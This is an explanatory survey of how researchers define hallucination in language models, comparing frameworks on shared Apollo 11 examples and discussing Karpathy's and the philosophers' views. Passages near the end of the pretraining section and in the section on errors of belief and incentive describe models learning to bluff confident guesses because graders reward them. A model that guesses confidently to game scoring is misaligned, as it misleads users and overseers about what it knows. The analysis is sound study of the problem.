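# What counts as hallucination in language models, and whether it can be constrained rather than eliminated

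## Models, claims and references

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. Their answers are usually fluent but sometimes wrong. A chatbot may cite a court case that never took place, or include something in a summary that is not in the original document. Researchers and journalists call this hallucination.

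Researchers who study hallucination mostly haven't agreed on what the term means. *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP* (Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 103 peer-reviewed papers on the subject. Only 44 defined the term, and the audit found 31 different frameworks for it.

Studies in this literature address what should count as a hallucination and whether developers can eliminate hallucinations or only limit them. The second question is hard to answer without first settling the definition, because keeping a model from contradicting a document it has been given is much easier than keeping it from ever making a false statement about the world.

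### How a model produces text

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. In a step called sampling, the program then picks one token, usually by a random draw that favors likelier tokens. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until it draws a special token that marks the end.

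Suppose the text so far is "Apollo 11 lifted off from the state of" and each word is one token. A model might give "Florida" a probability of 0.6, "Texas" 0.3 and "California" 0.1. These numbers are invented, and a real model would spread some probability over many thousands of other tokens. Florida is correct, but sampling from these probabilities would produce "Texas" about three times in ten, and the model would then continue from "Texas" as it would from any other text.

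Operators can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, written T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they again add up to one:

new probability of a token = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, Florida rises to about 0.78, while Texas falls to 0.20 and California to 0.02. At 2, the three probabilities are roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so the model gives unlikely answers more often. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 1.

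A low temperature would prevent most of the errors in this example, but only because the model already ranked the right answer first. Temperature never changes the order of the candidates. If the model had given Texas 0.6 and Florida 0.3, lowering the temperature would produce "Texas" on every run. In *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Brunello (2026) treats randomness in sampling as one of several possible contributors to hallucination, alongside poor training data and gaps in the model's knowledge.

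### Where the probabilities come from

Most of what determines these probabilities happens in pretraining. Developers take a network with billions of adjustable numbers, run an enormous quantity of text through it, and keep adjusting the numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Lecture notes from MIT write out the quantity that this process drives down, the cross-entropy loss. For a text made of tokens x₁ to xₙ it is

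loss = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

averaged over the training texts. Each term depends on the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 for that token adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3.

The loss has no term for truth. The MIT notes do divide statements into a valid set and an erroneous set, and they use birthdays to show how much larger the erroneous set is, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. But that division is used only to analyse the model afterwards. If a web page in the training data contains the sentence "The Moon landings were faked", training raises the probability of those words in that context by the same procedure it applies to a sentence from a NASA mission report. OpenAI's September 2025 post *Why language models hallucinate*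 likewise notes that pretraining attaches no "true/false" labels to statements and gives the model only positive examples.

Developers could not easily add such labels either. Brunello puts the pretraining data of small open models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 at roughly 2 to 15 trillion tokens. All of Wikipedia is about 6.3 billion tokens, or about 0.3% of the lower figure. Much of the rest comes from the open web, including forums and social media, and nobody can verify it passage by passage. *Why language models hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's post of the same name, argues mathematically that the training objective would lead to errors even if the training text contained none.

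Pretraining teaches a model facts about the world as a by-product of predicting text, and it does this best where many texts agree. "Florida" follows mentions of the Apollo 11 launch in far more documents than "Texas" does, so a model that predicts text well will usually get the launch site right. OpenAI notes that large models rarely misspell words or leave brackets open, and it attributes the difference between these errors and factual ones to the kinds of patterns in the data. Spelling follows patterns that recur in almost every document, whereas a stranger's birthday may appear only once, and no amount of other text would help a model work it out.

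Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers, and then on its own answers after people or automatic graders have scored them.

Here judgements about truth can enter, because a grader can mark down false answers. How much this helps depends on the marking scheme. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. OpenAI argues that models will keep learning to guess as long as the main scoreboards reward it.

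### Claims, references and two kinds of agreement

To decide whether an output contains a hallucination, a checker has to split it into claims and compare each claim with a reference. A claim is a single statement in the output that the checker can judge true, false or undetermined. The reference is a source text, the training data, the real world, or a fictional world that the user has defined.

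Whether an answer is judged correct can depend on the reference it is checked against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a model receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address, which is correct when checked against the real world but wrong when checked against the passage.

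Breaking an output into claims takes some judgement too. Liu and colleagues warn against treating "X is true" and "X is likely true" as the same claim. In their scheme, "likely" alone is too vague to check, but "70% likely" is specific enough. If nobody can evaluate a claim, they want checkers to mark it as unknown or ambiguous rather than automatically count it as a hallucination.

Two terms name the most common comparisons. Faithfulness is agreement with the input, and factuality is agreement with the world. A perfectly faithful summary of a mistaken article will repeat the mistake. The opposite case, a true statement with no basis in the input, causes more trouble for definitions, and a small example helps to show why. Take this news item:

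> Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the surface. Michael Collins stayed in orbit around the Moon.

Here are four one-line summaries of it.

| Name | Summary | Checked against the item | Checked against the world | Kind of hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Two Apollo 11 astronauts walked on the Moon while a third stayed in orbit. | Supported | True | None |
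| Swapped | Armstrong and Collins walked on the Moon while Aldrin stayed in orbit. | Contradicted | False | Intrinsic |
| Florida | Apollo 11, launched from Florida, landed on the Moon in July 1969. | Launch site undetermined | True | Extrinsic |
| Texas | Apollo 11, launched from Texas, landed on the Moon in July 1969. | Launch site undetermined | False | Extrinsic |

An intrinsic hallucination is a claim that contradicts the input. For example, the Swapped summary takes every name and action from the news item but attributes the actions to the wrong people. An extrinsic hallucination, in the source sense, is a claim that the input neither supports nor refutes. The qualifier is needed because some researchers use "extrinsic" for a claim that conflicts with the training data. The Florida and Texas summaries are both extrinsic in the source sense, and a checker with only the news item could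 not tell which of them was true.

The distinction comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. Maynez and colleagues did not count paraphrase, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as hallucination, so the Supported summary passes even though the words "two" and "a third" do not appear in the item. They defined "intrinsic" a little more loosely than is usual today, when the definition requires a contradiction. One of their articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. A system summarised it with the words "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Maynez and colleagues called this intrinsic because it misrepresents material from the article, although their stated ground was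 only that the article does not confirm it.

In a real case like the Florida summary, one system summarizing the same article placed the mayoral election in 2016. The year was correct but did not appear in the article. The journalist who wrote the BBC's own summary had added it too, and so had also hallucinated by the definition above. Maynez and colleagues accepted that consequence. They held that hallucinations in a summary are acceptable if they improve it and agree with both the document and background knowledge, though they acknowledged that the field had reached no consensus on this. Their position seems sensible for news, but a lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract has good reason to want nothing added, since a true fact from outside the contract is not one of its terms.

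### Where the word came from

In psychiatry, a hallucination is an experience that resembles perception but occurs without an external stimulus. Computer scientists borrowed the word several times, and in work on images they used it for a desirable result.

In *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, Mjolsness (1986) aimed to clean up noisy images of fingerprints. Mjolsness planned to build a network that generated plausible, clean fingerprint patterns from random input, then modify it so that a real, noisy print would produce a similar pattern without the noise. Mjolsness called the generation of patterns from random input "hallucination".

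Baker and Kanade (2000) did something similar with photographs in *Hallucinating Faces*. Their program enlarged face images from 24 by 32 pixels to 96 by 128, adding a great deal of detail that the small images did not contain. For each part of the face, it found the training photograph that best matched at low resolution and used that photograph's fine detail as a guide. They wrote that the additional pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated". With enough training photographs, the method beat a standard way of enlarging images on almost every face in their test. It did worse than the standard method on miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, because what it had learned about faces did not apply to them.

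In work on text, "hallucination" meant a fault from early on. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues date the earliest documented use in machine learning to Baker and Kanade, but *Why "Hallucination"?* (Pearson, 2024) describes a technical report from 1982. In it, John Irving Tait applied the word to FRUMP, an early program for analysing text. FRUMP would find in a text whatever fitted its expectations, "regardless of what the input text actually says", and Tait called this "the hallucination of matches". He thought it would probably be better for such a program to produce no analysis and indicate that it could not process the text. Pearson prefers the usage from image processing, where the word covers both correct and incorrect details, and would extend it to everything a chatbot produces.

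The use of "hallucination" to mean a fault became established in machine translation. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, applied the term to translations "completely untethered from the source material", and found that a simple search could uncover them. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) gives an example in which a system translates a German phrase about everyone's basic right to choose an occupation freely into English that starts "The privacy of any other claim, extraining standards". This output looks broken, but the greater danger, according to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), is that neural translation usually reads well, so users may have no warning when its content is wrong.

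A translation can always be checked against its source text, but a chatbot's answer often has no source. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report that the term "hallucination" became much more widely used with the launch of ChatGPT, when it came to refer to inaccuracies and factual mistakes. If someone asks a chatbot where Apollo 11 lifted off, without supplying a document, and it answers "Texas", the error can be found only by checking the answer against facts about the world.

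## Definitions compared on the same examples

Researchers usually illustrate a definition of hallucination with examples that suit it. Applying several definitions to the same examples makes their disagreements easier to see. The examples here are four summaries of a news item about Apollo 11. The summary labeled Supported is acceptable under all the definitions. In Swapped, Collins walks on the Moon instead of Aldrin. Florida adds the correct launch site, which the news item leaves out, and Texas adds a false one.

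### Five definitions

Maynez and colleagues count any unsupported addition as a hallucination, even if it is true, so Swapped, Florida and Texas are all hallucinations under their definition. They call cases like Florida, where the added information is correct, "factual hallucinations".

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* defines hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and many later papers repeat this wording. It keeps the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, so the Apollo summaries have the same labels as before. "Nonsensical" also covers garbled text, but none of the four examples contains any.

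Even genuine information can count as hallucination when the input is the only reference. The survey classes a model's reciting a person's email address or phone number from its training data as hallucination, because those details do not appear in the input.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) redrew the categories in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, partly because a chatbot often has no source document. Factuality hallucinations are claims that contradict known facts or that nobody can verify. One example credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. Another attributes the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed, to the construction of the Eiffel Tower. Faithfulness hallucinations conflict with the user's instructions, the supplied text, or another part of the same answer. In one example, a summary places the source of the Nile in the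 mountains of central Africa, while the supplied text places it in the Great Lakes region. In another, a model correctly reduces 2x + 3 = 11 to 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

These categories overlap. Swapped belongs in both because it contradicts the news item and is false. Texas is a factuality hallucination. Florida is hard to place, because Huang and colleagues describe unfaithfulness broadly, as divergence from the user's input, but illustrate conflict with a supplied text only with a contradiction. Another of their examples suggests that they would count Florida as unfaithful. In it, a model summarizing a news item about a "Dr. Kim" writes "Dr. Kim from South Korea", and they treat the added nationality as an error without saying whether it is true.

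Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object to including real-world facts in the definition. They reserve "factuality" for agreement with the world and define hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data or input. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input or lacks support in it. The Florida example is therefore intrinsic, although both earlier definitions that use these terms made it extrinsic.

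The Texas claim is an intrinsic hallucination for the same reason. It is probably extrinsic as well, since nearly all the training text on the subject will place the launch in Florida. It is impossible to be sure, because Bang and colleagues hold that a claim supported anywhere in the training data is not an extrinsic hallucination, and a single mistaken web page might count as support.

The OpenAI paper has the shortest definition of hallucinations, "plausible falsehoods". Kalai and Vempala, who later co-wrote that paper, quoted a similar 2023 definition from Merriam-Webster in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). By the OpenAI definition, Swapped and Texas are hallucinations, but Florida is not, because it is true. The OpenAI paper reserves the word "intrinsic" for answers that contradict the prompt. Its example is a question asking how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which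 DeepSeek-V3 answered with 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The correct answer is 1, and the evidence for it was in the question.

| Definition | Swapped | Florida (true) | Texas (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Intrinsic | Extrinsic, and a "factual hallucination" | Extrinsic |
| *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Huang and colleagues | Faithfulness and factuality | Unclear, perhaps faithfulness | Factuality, perhaps also faithfulness |
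| Bang and colleagues | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic, and probably extrinsic |
| OpenAI | Intrinsic | Not a hallucination | Extrinsic |

All the definitions count Swapped as a hallucination, but they disagree about almost all the other examples. Suppose a system wrote a hundred summaries like Florida, each with one true addition. The hallucination rate would be 100% under the definition of Maynez and colleagues and 0% under OpenAI's. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed framework for accountability in language model applications, gives no pooled figure for how often hallucinations occur because the studies it reviewed use incompatible definitions, prompts and subject areas.

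### How "extrinsic" changed its meaning

In the 2020 and 2022 papers, "extrinsic" described how a claim relates to a source document. When a user asks a question without supplying a document, the input neither supports nor contradicts "Florida" or "Texas", so both answers are extrinsic and the label doesn't distinguish between them.

Huang and colleagues had already loosened the term in 2023. Their introduction defines an extrinsic hallucination as output that a reader cannot verify from the source. A few pages later, they define it as output that a reader cannot verify from the source "or external knowledge bases". If an encyclopedia counts as a knowledge base, neither Florida nor Texas qualifies under the second definition, because a reader could use the encyclopedia to confirm one and refute the other.

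Bang and colleagues replaced the source with the training data. They described this as redefining the 2022 categories for large language models, and three of them (Ji, Bang and Pascale Fung) had worked on the 2022 survey. One reason they gave is that a definition based on the world needs an outside authority on what is true, which can be hard to find and controversial. Another is that hallucination and inaccuracy need different remedies. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure will hallucinate less without knowing any more, while giving it documents can make its answers more accurate.

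Bang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model whose training data ends in September 2023. A user asks about the latest Summer Olympics, and the model answers that they took place in Tokyo in 2021. The example is set in December 2024, after Paris had hosted the 2024 games, so the answer is wrong. They do not count it as a hallucination, since it matches the training data.

That seems reasonable for a model that is merely out of date, but the rule covers more than outdated answers. The April 2025 version mentions answers that are wrong because, for instance, the world has changed. Bang and colleagues dropped that example from the same sentence in the published version, which exempts any inaccurate answer consistent with the training data. So a model that repeats "The Moon landings were faked" from a web page in its training data has not hallucinated. This distinction may be useful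 to a developer who wants to know whether a model invented a claim or learned it, but it doesn't help a user decide whether to believe the claim.

The rule is also hard to apply, because the relevant sentence could be anywhere in a leading model's training data, which is vast and often opaque. Bang and colleagues work around this by writing their test questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on.

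Theorists can avoid the difficulty by stipulating what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) describes a mathematical framework by Kalai and Vempala in which a fact is anything that the source of the training documents has some chance of producing. If that source is Wikipedia, any statement the model produces that Wikipedia does not contain is a hallucination, even the correct birthday of someone Wikipedia doesn't cover.

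Other writers have merged or confused the meanings. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes extrinsic hallucinations as "inconsistent with training data or reality", and OpenAI's paper uses nearly the same phrase. The Tokyo answer is consistent with the training data but inconsistent with reality, so the "or" obscures the distinction that Bang and colleagues insist on. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, use the training sense but credit it to the 2022 survey, which defined the term by the source. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) explains "intrinsic" as "model-driven" and "extrinsic" as "knowledge-driven", which makes the terms describe causes.

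The source sense is also still in use. *HAD* (2025) uses it when summarizing earlier surveys, and so does Brunello, whose example is a model that is given a text about the colors of apples and replies "All apples are delicious!" Readers therefore need to know which sense a paper uses before they can interpret its reported rate of extrinsic hallucination.

### True but unfaithful

Faithfulness and factuality differ whenever the input is wrong or incomplete. Hajji and colleagues imagine an input stating that Google was founded in 2001 and a model that answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the input. Bang and colleagues use a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. When the user asks where the document says they took place, the model answers Paris.

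Under the usual split between faithfulness and factuality, a factually correct output can still be unfaithful. Maynez and colleagues and the 2022 survey both define faithfulness by the input alone, and the scheme of Huang and colleagues has a category for conflicts with a supplied text. The Google answer is factual and unfaithful. Hajji and colleagues describe it the same way, but they think such cases show that the split is inadequate, because they mistakenly take it to count every factually correct output as faithful.

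Whether an unfaithful answer is a mistake depends on the request. In the Mars case, the request included the words "according to the document", so an unfaithful answer is clearly a mistake. If a user only asked when Google was founded, and an attached file gave the wrong date, a good assistant would give the right date and point out the discrepancy.

Some taxonomies go further and include outputs whose only fault is that they don't do what the user asked. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. They class this as a faithfulness hallucination, although the reply is true. *LAAF* lists accurate but unresponsive answers among its five types of hallucination, along with ethical violations, which makes the term broad enough to cover most of the ways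 a chatbot can fail a user.

### Confidence as a condition

OpenAI's paper describes hallucinations as "overconfident" as well as plausible. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) makes confidence a requirement, defining a hallucination as an incorrect answer that does not openly express uncertainty. Under this definition, the incorrect answer "Texas" is a hallucination, while "I'm not sure, but maybe Texas" is not, because the hedge warns the reader to check.

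Of 91 papers examined from five major conferences, all with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. In a survey of 24 of the papers' first authors, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so.

Kim and colleagues then sort hallucinations by rewording the question without adding hints. If some rewording gets the answer "Florida", the model had the knowledge but failed to apply it. They call this a semantic illusion, after a psychological effect. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", although they know it was Noah. If no rewording works, they call the error a confabulation. They recommend trying about ten rewordings, and acknowledge that further attempts can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion but never the reverse.

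Their formal labeling rule does not quite fit their definition. The rule gives each question one label, based on the answers to all its rewordings. If the first answer is not correct but a later one is, the label is semantic illusion, which counts as hallucination. A model that first says "I don't know" and then, asked differently, says "Florida" is therefore counted as hallucinating, even though it said nothing false. And a model that answers "Texas" without hedging can avoid the label if it never gives the right answer and expresses uncertainty under at least one rewording.

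*LAAF* rejects confident delivery as the defining property of hallucination because a model may hedge a well-supported claim and flatly assert an unsupported one. Kim and colleagues could accept that tone is a poor guide to truth, since this is what makes confident errors dangerous. But the two definitions classify "maybe Texas" differently. Under *LAAF*'s definition it is a hallucination, because neither the input nor the world supports it, while under Kim and colleagues' definition it is an honest expression of doubt.

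### A definition that leaves the reference open

Liu and colleagues, who first posted their paper in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026, do not choose among these references. They treat the reference as a variable that anyone reporting a hallucination has to fill in. Their framework has four parts:

- **W, the reference world model**, is the standard of truth. Formally it is a triple (S, H, R): a set of possible states of the world, a set of possible histories of the interaction, and rules that determine which combinations of the two are allowed.
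- **V, the view function**, selects the part of W that is relevant to a given input x. In practice Liu and colleagues use it for what the model can see.
- **P, the conflict policy**, determines which source wins when sources disagree.
- **T, the truth function**, takes the input x and a claim c and returns true, false or unknown, given W and P.

"World model" usually means an AI system's internal picture of its surroundings. Here W is what that picture ought to match. It can be a document, a database, a chess position or a running program. If C(y) is the set of claims that a user can observe in an output y, the definition reads:

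y is hallucinated with respect to (W, P) if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y)

V does not appear in this last step, and it is more useful for explaining an error than for identifying one. In one of their examples, a model given no documents generates the claim that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. V is empty, but the claim is still false because W includes the official prize records whether or not the model has access to them.

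An answer counts as a hallucination under this definition if it contains even one false claim. OpenAI's paper counts errors the same way when it applies its mathematics to hallucination. This rule makes long answers look worse. If each claim independently had a 99% chance of being right, about 10% of answers with ten claims would contain a falsehood, and about 63% of answers with a hundred claims would. A developer could therefore reduce the rate just by making the model's answers shorter.

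### Sherlock Holmes, Freedonia and the missing button

Liu and colleagues do not fill in the variables for their Sherlock Holmes example, but we can. T returns false for the claim that Holmes has no real address if W is the Baker Street passage and P ranks that passage above everything else, and true if W is the real world.

In the Freedonia case, a user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast, above New York, and asks for its capital. The system retrieves an encyclopedia entry saying that Freedonia is a fictional country in the 1933 Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup* and has no real capital. The model still answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people. Here P ranks retrieved documents above both the user's premise and the model's memory. Liu and colleagues mark the claims about the capital and its location as false, and the claim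 about the population as unknown.

The verdict on the population claim is puzzling. The paper explains that Freedonia's population in its fictional world is unknown, but it judges the claim about the capital against the real world, where Freedonia does not exist. By that standard, the population claim should also be false. The paper judges one answer against two references, which is the sort of confusion the framework is supposed to prevent.

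Changing P has a more useful effect. Suppose the user is writing a comic novel and wants to keep its premise. P now ranks the user's invented world above the encyclopedia. That world doesn't specify the capital's name, so "Freedstadt", which may be what the novelist wanted, goes from false to unknown and is no longer a hallucination.

The last case involves an agent, a model that takes actions in software. It is told to find and click the "Submit" button on a payment form, but the form's only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent says it will click Submit and issues a command to do so. W is the web page's code, and under its rules the page contains exactly the elements listed there. P gives the page priority over the instructions. The command falsely implies that a Submit button exists, so Liu and colleagues call it a hallucination, even though the user's wording suggested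 the same.

They separate this from two other failures. An agent that sees the buttons correctly has made a planning error if it chooses a bad action, and has failed to follow instructions if it ignores its goal. Giving the French capital instead of a Spanish translation would be a failure to follow instructions, so this definition is narrower than Huang and colleagues' definition in this case.

### What happens to a true addition

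Liu and colleagues say that their definition subsumes the earlier ones, but the Apollo summaries show that it does so only with some adjustment. Suppose W is the news item and P settles any conflict in the item's favor. Supported is then true and Swapped is false, as they should be. Florida and Texas are both unknown, because the item does not mention a launch site. Only false claims count as hallucinations, so neither summary is one. The definition therefore no longer covers the old extrinsic category, which included Texas, even though that summary is false.

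An evaluator can restore the category by treating the source as complete. Liu and colleagues do this in their summarization example, though they put the condition among the rules of W rather than in P. In the example, an article reports that TechCorp's quarterly revenue was $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion analysts expected, and that its chief executive attributed the shortfall to supply chain disruptions. The model writes that the company exceeded expectations and that the chief executive praised its strong performance, and Liu and colleagues mark both claims false.

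Only the first plainly contradicts the article. An executive can both explain a shortfall and praise the company, so the claim about praise would be closer to unknown without the further rule that the article is "a complete and authoritative description of the events".

Logicians call this a closed-world assumption, meaning that anything the record does not contain is false. Florida and Texas then both count as hallucinations, as Maynez and colleagues intended. But if "Apollo 11 lifted off from Florida" counts as false, then "Apollo 11 did not lift off from Florida" counts as true, and a summary could include that sentence without penalty even though Apollo 11 did lift off from Florida.

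It would be better to leave the source incomplete and change the final rule for summaries so that every claim must come out true. An unknown claim would then fail, as it does under the 2020 definition. But the same rule would no longer apply to all tasks, and Liu and colleagues explicitly do not want evaluators to treat unknown claims as hallucinations automatically.

Using the real world as W does not solve the problem either. It separates Florida from Texas correctly, but it would allow a contract summary to include any fact from outside the contract.

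The garbled mistranslation that begins "The privacy of any other claim" asserts nothing that anyone could check, so C(y) may be empty. An evaluator could reasonably say that a translation implies that it means the same as its source, just as clicking a button implies that the button exists. But the classification can then depend heavily on the step that extracts the claims.

### Errors of belief and errors of incentive

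Liu and colleagues would use "hallucination" only for cases where the model's picture of the world is wrong. They exclude planning errors and also what they call incentive or reward errors, in which a model may internally represent its uncertainty but has been trained or told to sound confident anyway.

Their formal rule cannot make that exclusion. Two models might both answer "Texas", one because it has learned the wrong launch site and the other because it has no reliable answer but has learned that graders reward a guess. The claim and W are the same in both cases, so T returns false for both. Telling the models apart would take evidence about their internal workings, and the definition is deliberately limited to claims that a user can observe.

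They also seem to forget the exclusion later, when they discuss using chess as a test. They write that a model could have an excellent internal model of the board and still hallucinate by making overconfident statements under partial information. If the exclusion held, much of what OpenAI's paper discusses would not be hallucination, since it compares models to students who bluff in exams because a blank earns nothing. Keeping the rule and dropping the exclusion would be simpler. "Hallucination" would then describe an output, and researchers would need other evidence to determine whether ignorance or bad incentives produced it.

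### Replies to rival views, and limits

OpenAI's paper is also Liu and colleagues' main example of a rival view, that hallucination is mostly a matter of calibration. Calibration is the match between the probability a model assigns to its answers and how often they are right. On this view, the model's fault is answering when it should have admitted that it did not know. Liu and colleagues reply with a variant of the button case in which the page does have a Submit button, but the agent's internal picture leaves it out. A well-calibrated agent might avoid a false claim by saying that it is unsure how to proceed, but the payment would still not go through.

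The example shows that a calibrated system can still be incompetent. Liu and colleagues agree that the cautious agent has not hallucinated, so the example does not count against defining hallucination as overconfident error. The two sides nearly agree on the narrower question of how to stop false claims.

Retrieval lets a model look things up instead of relying on memory. Liu and colleagues accept that this substantially reduces hallucination, and explain the reduction as a change in V that lets the model see more of W. They reject the view that retrieval will solve the problem, because a model can still misread what it retrieves or fail to resolve a conflict between documents. Retrieval also does little for questions that require inference, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled.

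The last objection is that nobody needs a common definition, because summarization, question answering and agents each have their own measures and remedies. Liu and colleagues respond that a shared framework can predict which remedies will carry over from one task to another. They argue that looking things up helps when W consists of documents but barely helps when W is the state of a running program. The framework also explains how a model can become more faithful in summaries while becoming less accurate about the world, because the two are tested against different references. This is their best argument for the framework, although a benchmark designer could get much of the benefit by stating which reference each test uses.

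They acknowledge that the framework leaves much undecided. Evaluators still have to choose how to split an output into claims and how to treat hedged ones. When sources disagree, the choice of P may be subjective. No complete W exists for open questions about the world, so they recommend a bounded and dated substitute, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. An evaluator then measures consistency with that substitute rather than truth.

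Two opposed definitions can lead to the same test when Wikipedia is the substitute for both. Bang and colleagues reject the world as a reference and use Wikipedia to stand in for the training data, while an evaluator who follows Liu and colleagues can use it to stand in for the world. Both would mark "Texas" wrong as the launch site of Apollo 11. They would disagree about the Tokyo Olympics if the Wikipedia snapshot was newer than the model's training data.

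## The argument that everything a model generates is hallucination

Every definition compared so far divides outputs into hallucinations and the rest. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former senior director of AI at Tesla, questioned that division in a post on X on 9 December 2023, writing that "In some sense, hallucination is all LLMs do" (quoted in Willison 2023). He called language models "dream machines". In his account, a prompt starts the dream, the model continues it from a "hazy recollection" of its training documents, and most of the time the result is useful. People call it hallucination only when they judge the result to be factually incorrect, although the model is doing "what it always does".

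Karpathy meant this partly as praise. The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* reports his contrast with search engines, which have a "creativity problem" because they can return only existing content. Karpathy also distinguished the model from the products built around it, and his post ends by agreeing that an assistant such as ChatGPT does have a hallucination problem, which developers should fix. Neowin's *Bug or a feature?* left that out of its headline, which states that "dream machines" don't have the problem.

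### The argument step by step

The post is informal. Written out as an argument, with some steps added that it leaves implicit, it runs like this:

1. A model produces its true outputs and its false outputs by the same process.
2. That process never consults a reference, such as a source text or the real world.
3. So the difference between a true output and a false one appears only when a reader checks them.
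4. So if the false outputs are hallucinations, the true ones are too.

The Apollo example makes the first three steps look plausible. A random draw decides whether the user sees "Florida" or "Texas", and the draw doesn't use any launch record. A reader who doesn't already know where Apollo 11 lifted off can't tell from the sentence whether the location is correct.

The conclusion that everything a model generates is hallucination follows only if "hallucination" should describe how an output was produced rather than how it compares with a reference. A weather model produces its good and bad forecasts with the same equations, but that doesn't make all its forecasts wrong.

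People who repeat the slogan may also mean different things by it. Some mean that a model generates everything by the same process. Others mean that a true output is just a hallucination that happens to be right. Still others mean that open-ended tasks, such as writing a story, have no single reference against which an output could be false. The first claim could be correct even if the other two were wrong, and evidence from inside a model bears only on that claim.

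### A word for every output

The claim about the output is the easiest to reject. If every output is a hallucination, every model has a hallucination rate of 100%, and telling a colleague that a summary contains one gives them no information. Users would still need a word that applied to the Texas summary but not the Florida one. Pearson's preferred usage, from image processing, has the same problem, since Baker and Kanade needed a separate measure of how well their method reconstructed faces.

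The argument is still useful as a reminder that a correct answer is no evidence that the model checked anything. Users who have seen ten correct answers may assume that it did. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) builds on this point by separating "evidence-backed" generation, which draws on supplied data, retrieved passages, explicit computation or citations, from "prior-only" generation, which draws on what the model learned in training. Both are necessary. The paper uses a narrower definition of hallucination, in which a system presents prior-only output as if it were backed by evidence.

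This keeps Karpathy's observation about the process without treating every output as a fault. But it doesn't separate true outputs from false ones. A model that answers "Florida" without consulting a document is generating from its prior alone. If it adds "according to NASA's records" without having looked at any, it has overstated its evidence, even though the launch site is right. Most users would want a warning about that, but they would want a different and more urgent one if the model had wrongly answered "Texas."

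### Bullshit in the technical sense

In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argued that ChatGPT is bullshit. They took the term from Harry Frankfurt, whose 1986 essay distinguishes liars, who care what the truth is because they want to hide it, from bullshitters, who pay no attention to it. Fisher (2024), replying to the Glasgow philosophers, gives the example of a visiting politician who tells an audience that the town's people make it wonderful. The politician neither knows nor cares whether this is true, and only wants to seem sincere.

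Frankfurt's bullshitter also tries to mislead the audience about what is going on. A program may have no intentions, so Hicks and colleagues made this condition optional. Their "hard" bullshit includes the attempt to mislead, while "soft" bullshit requires only indifference to the truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. If it has no intentions, it cannot intend to convey truths. Any intentions it does have come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing rather than accurate text.

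The second half of that argument fits pretraining better than ChatGPT. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) lists factual accuracy among the aims of post-training with human feedback. Scorers can reward an answer that only looks accurate, so the philosophers' worry remains. But developers who mark down false answers are not indifferent to truth, and their marking changes what the model produces.

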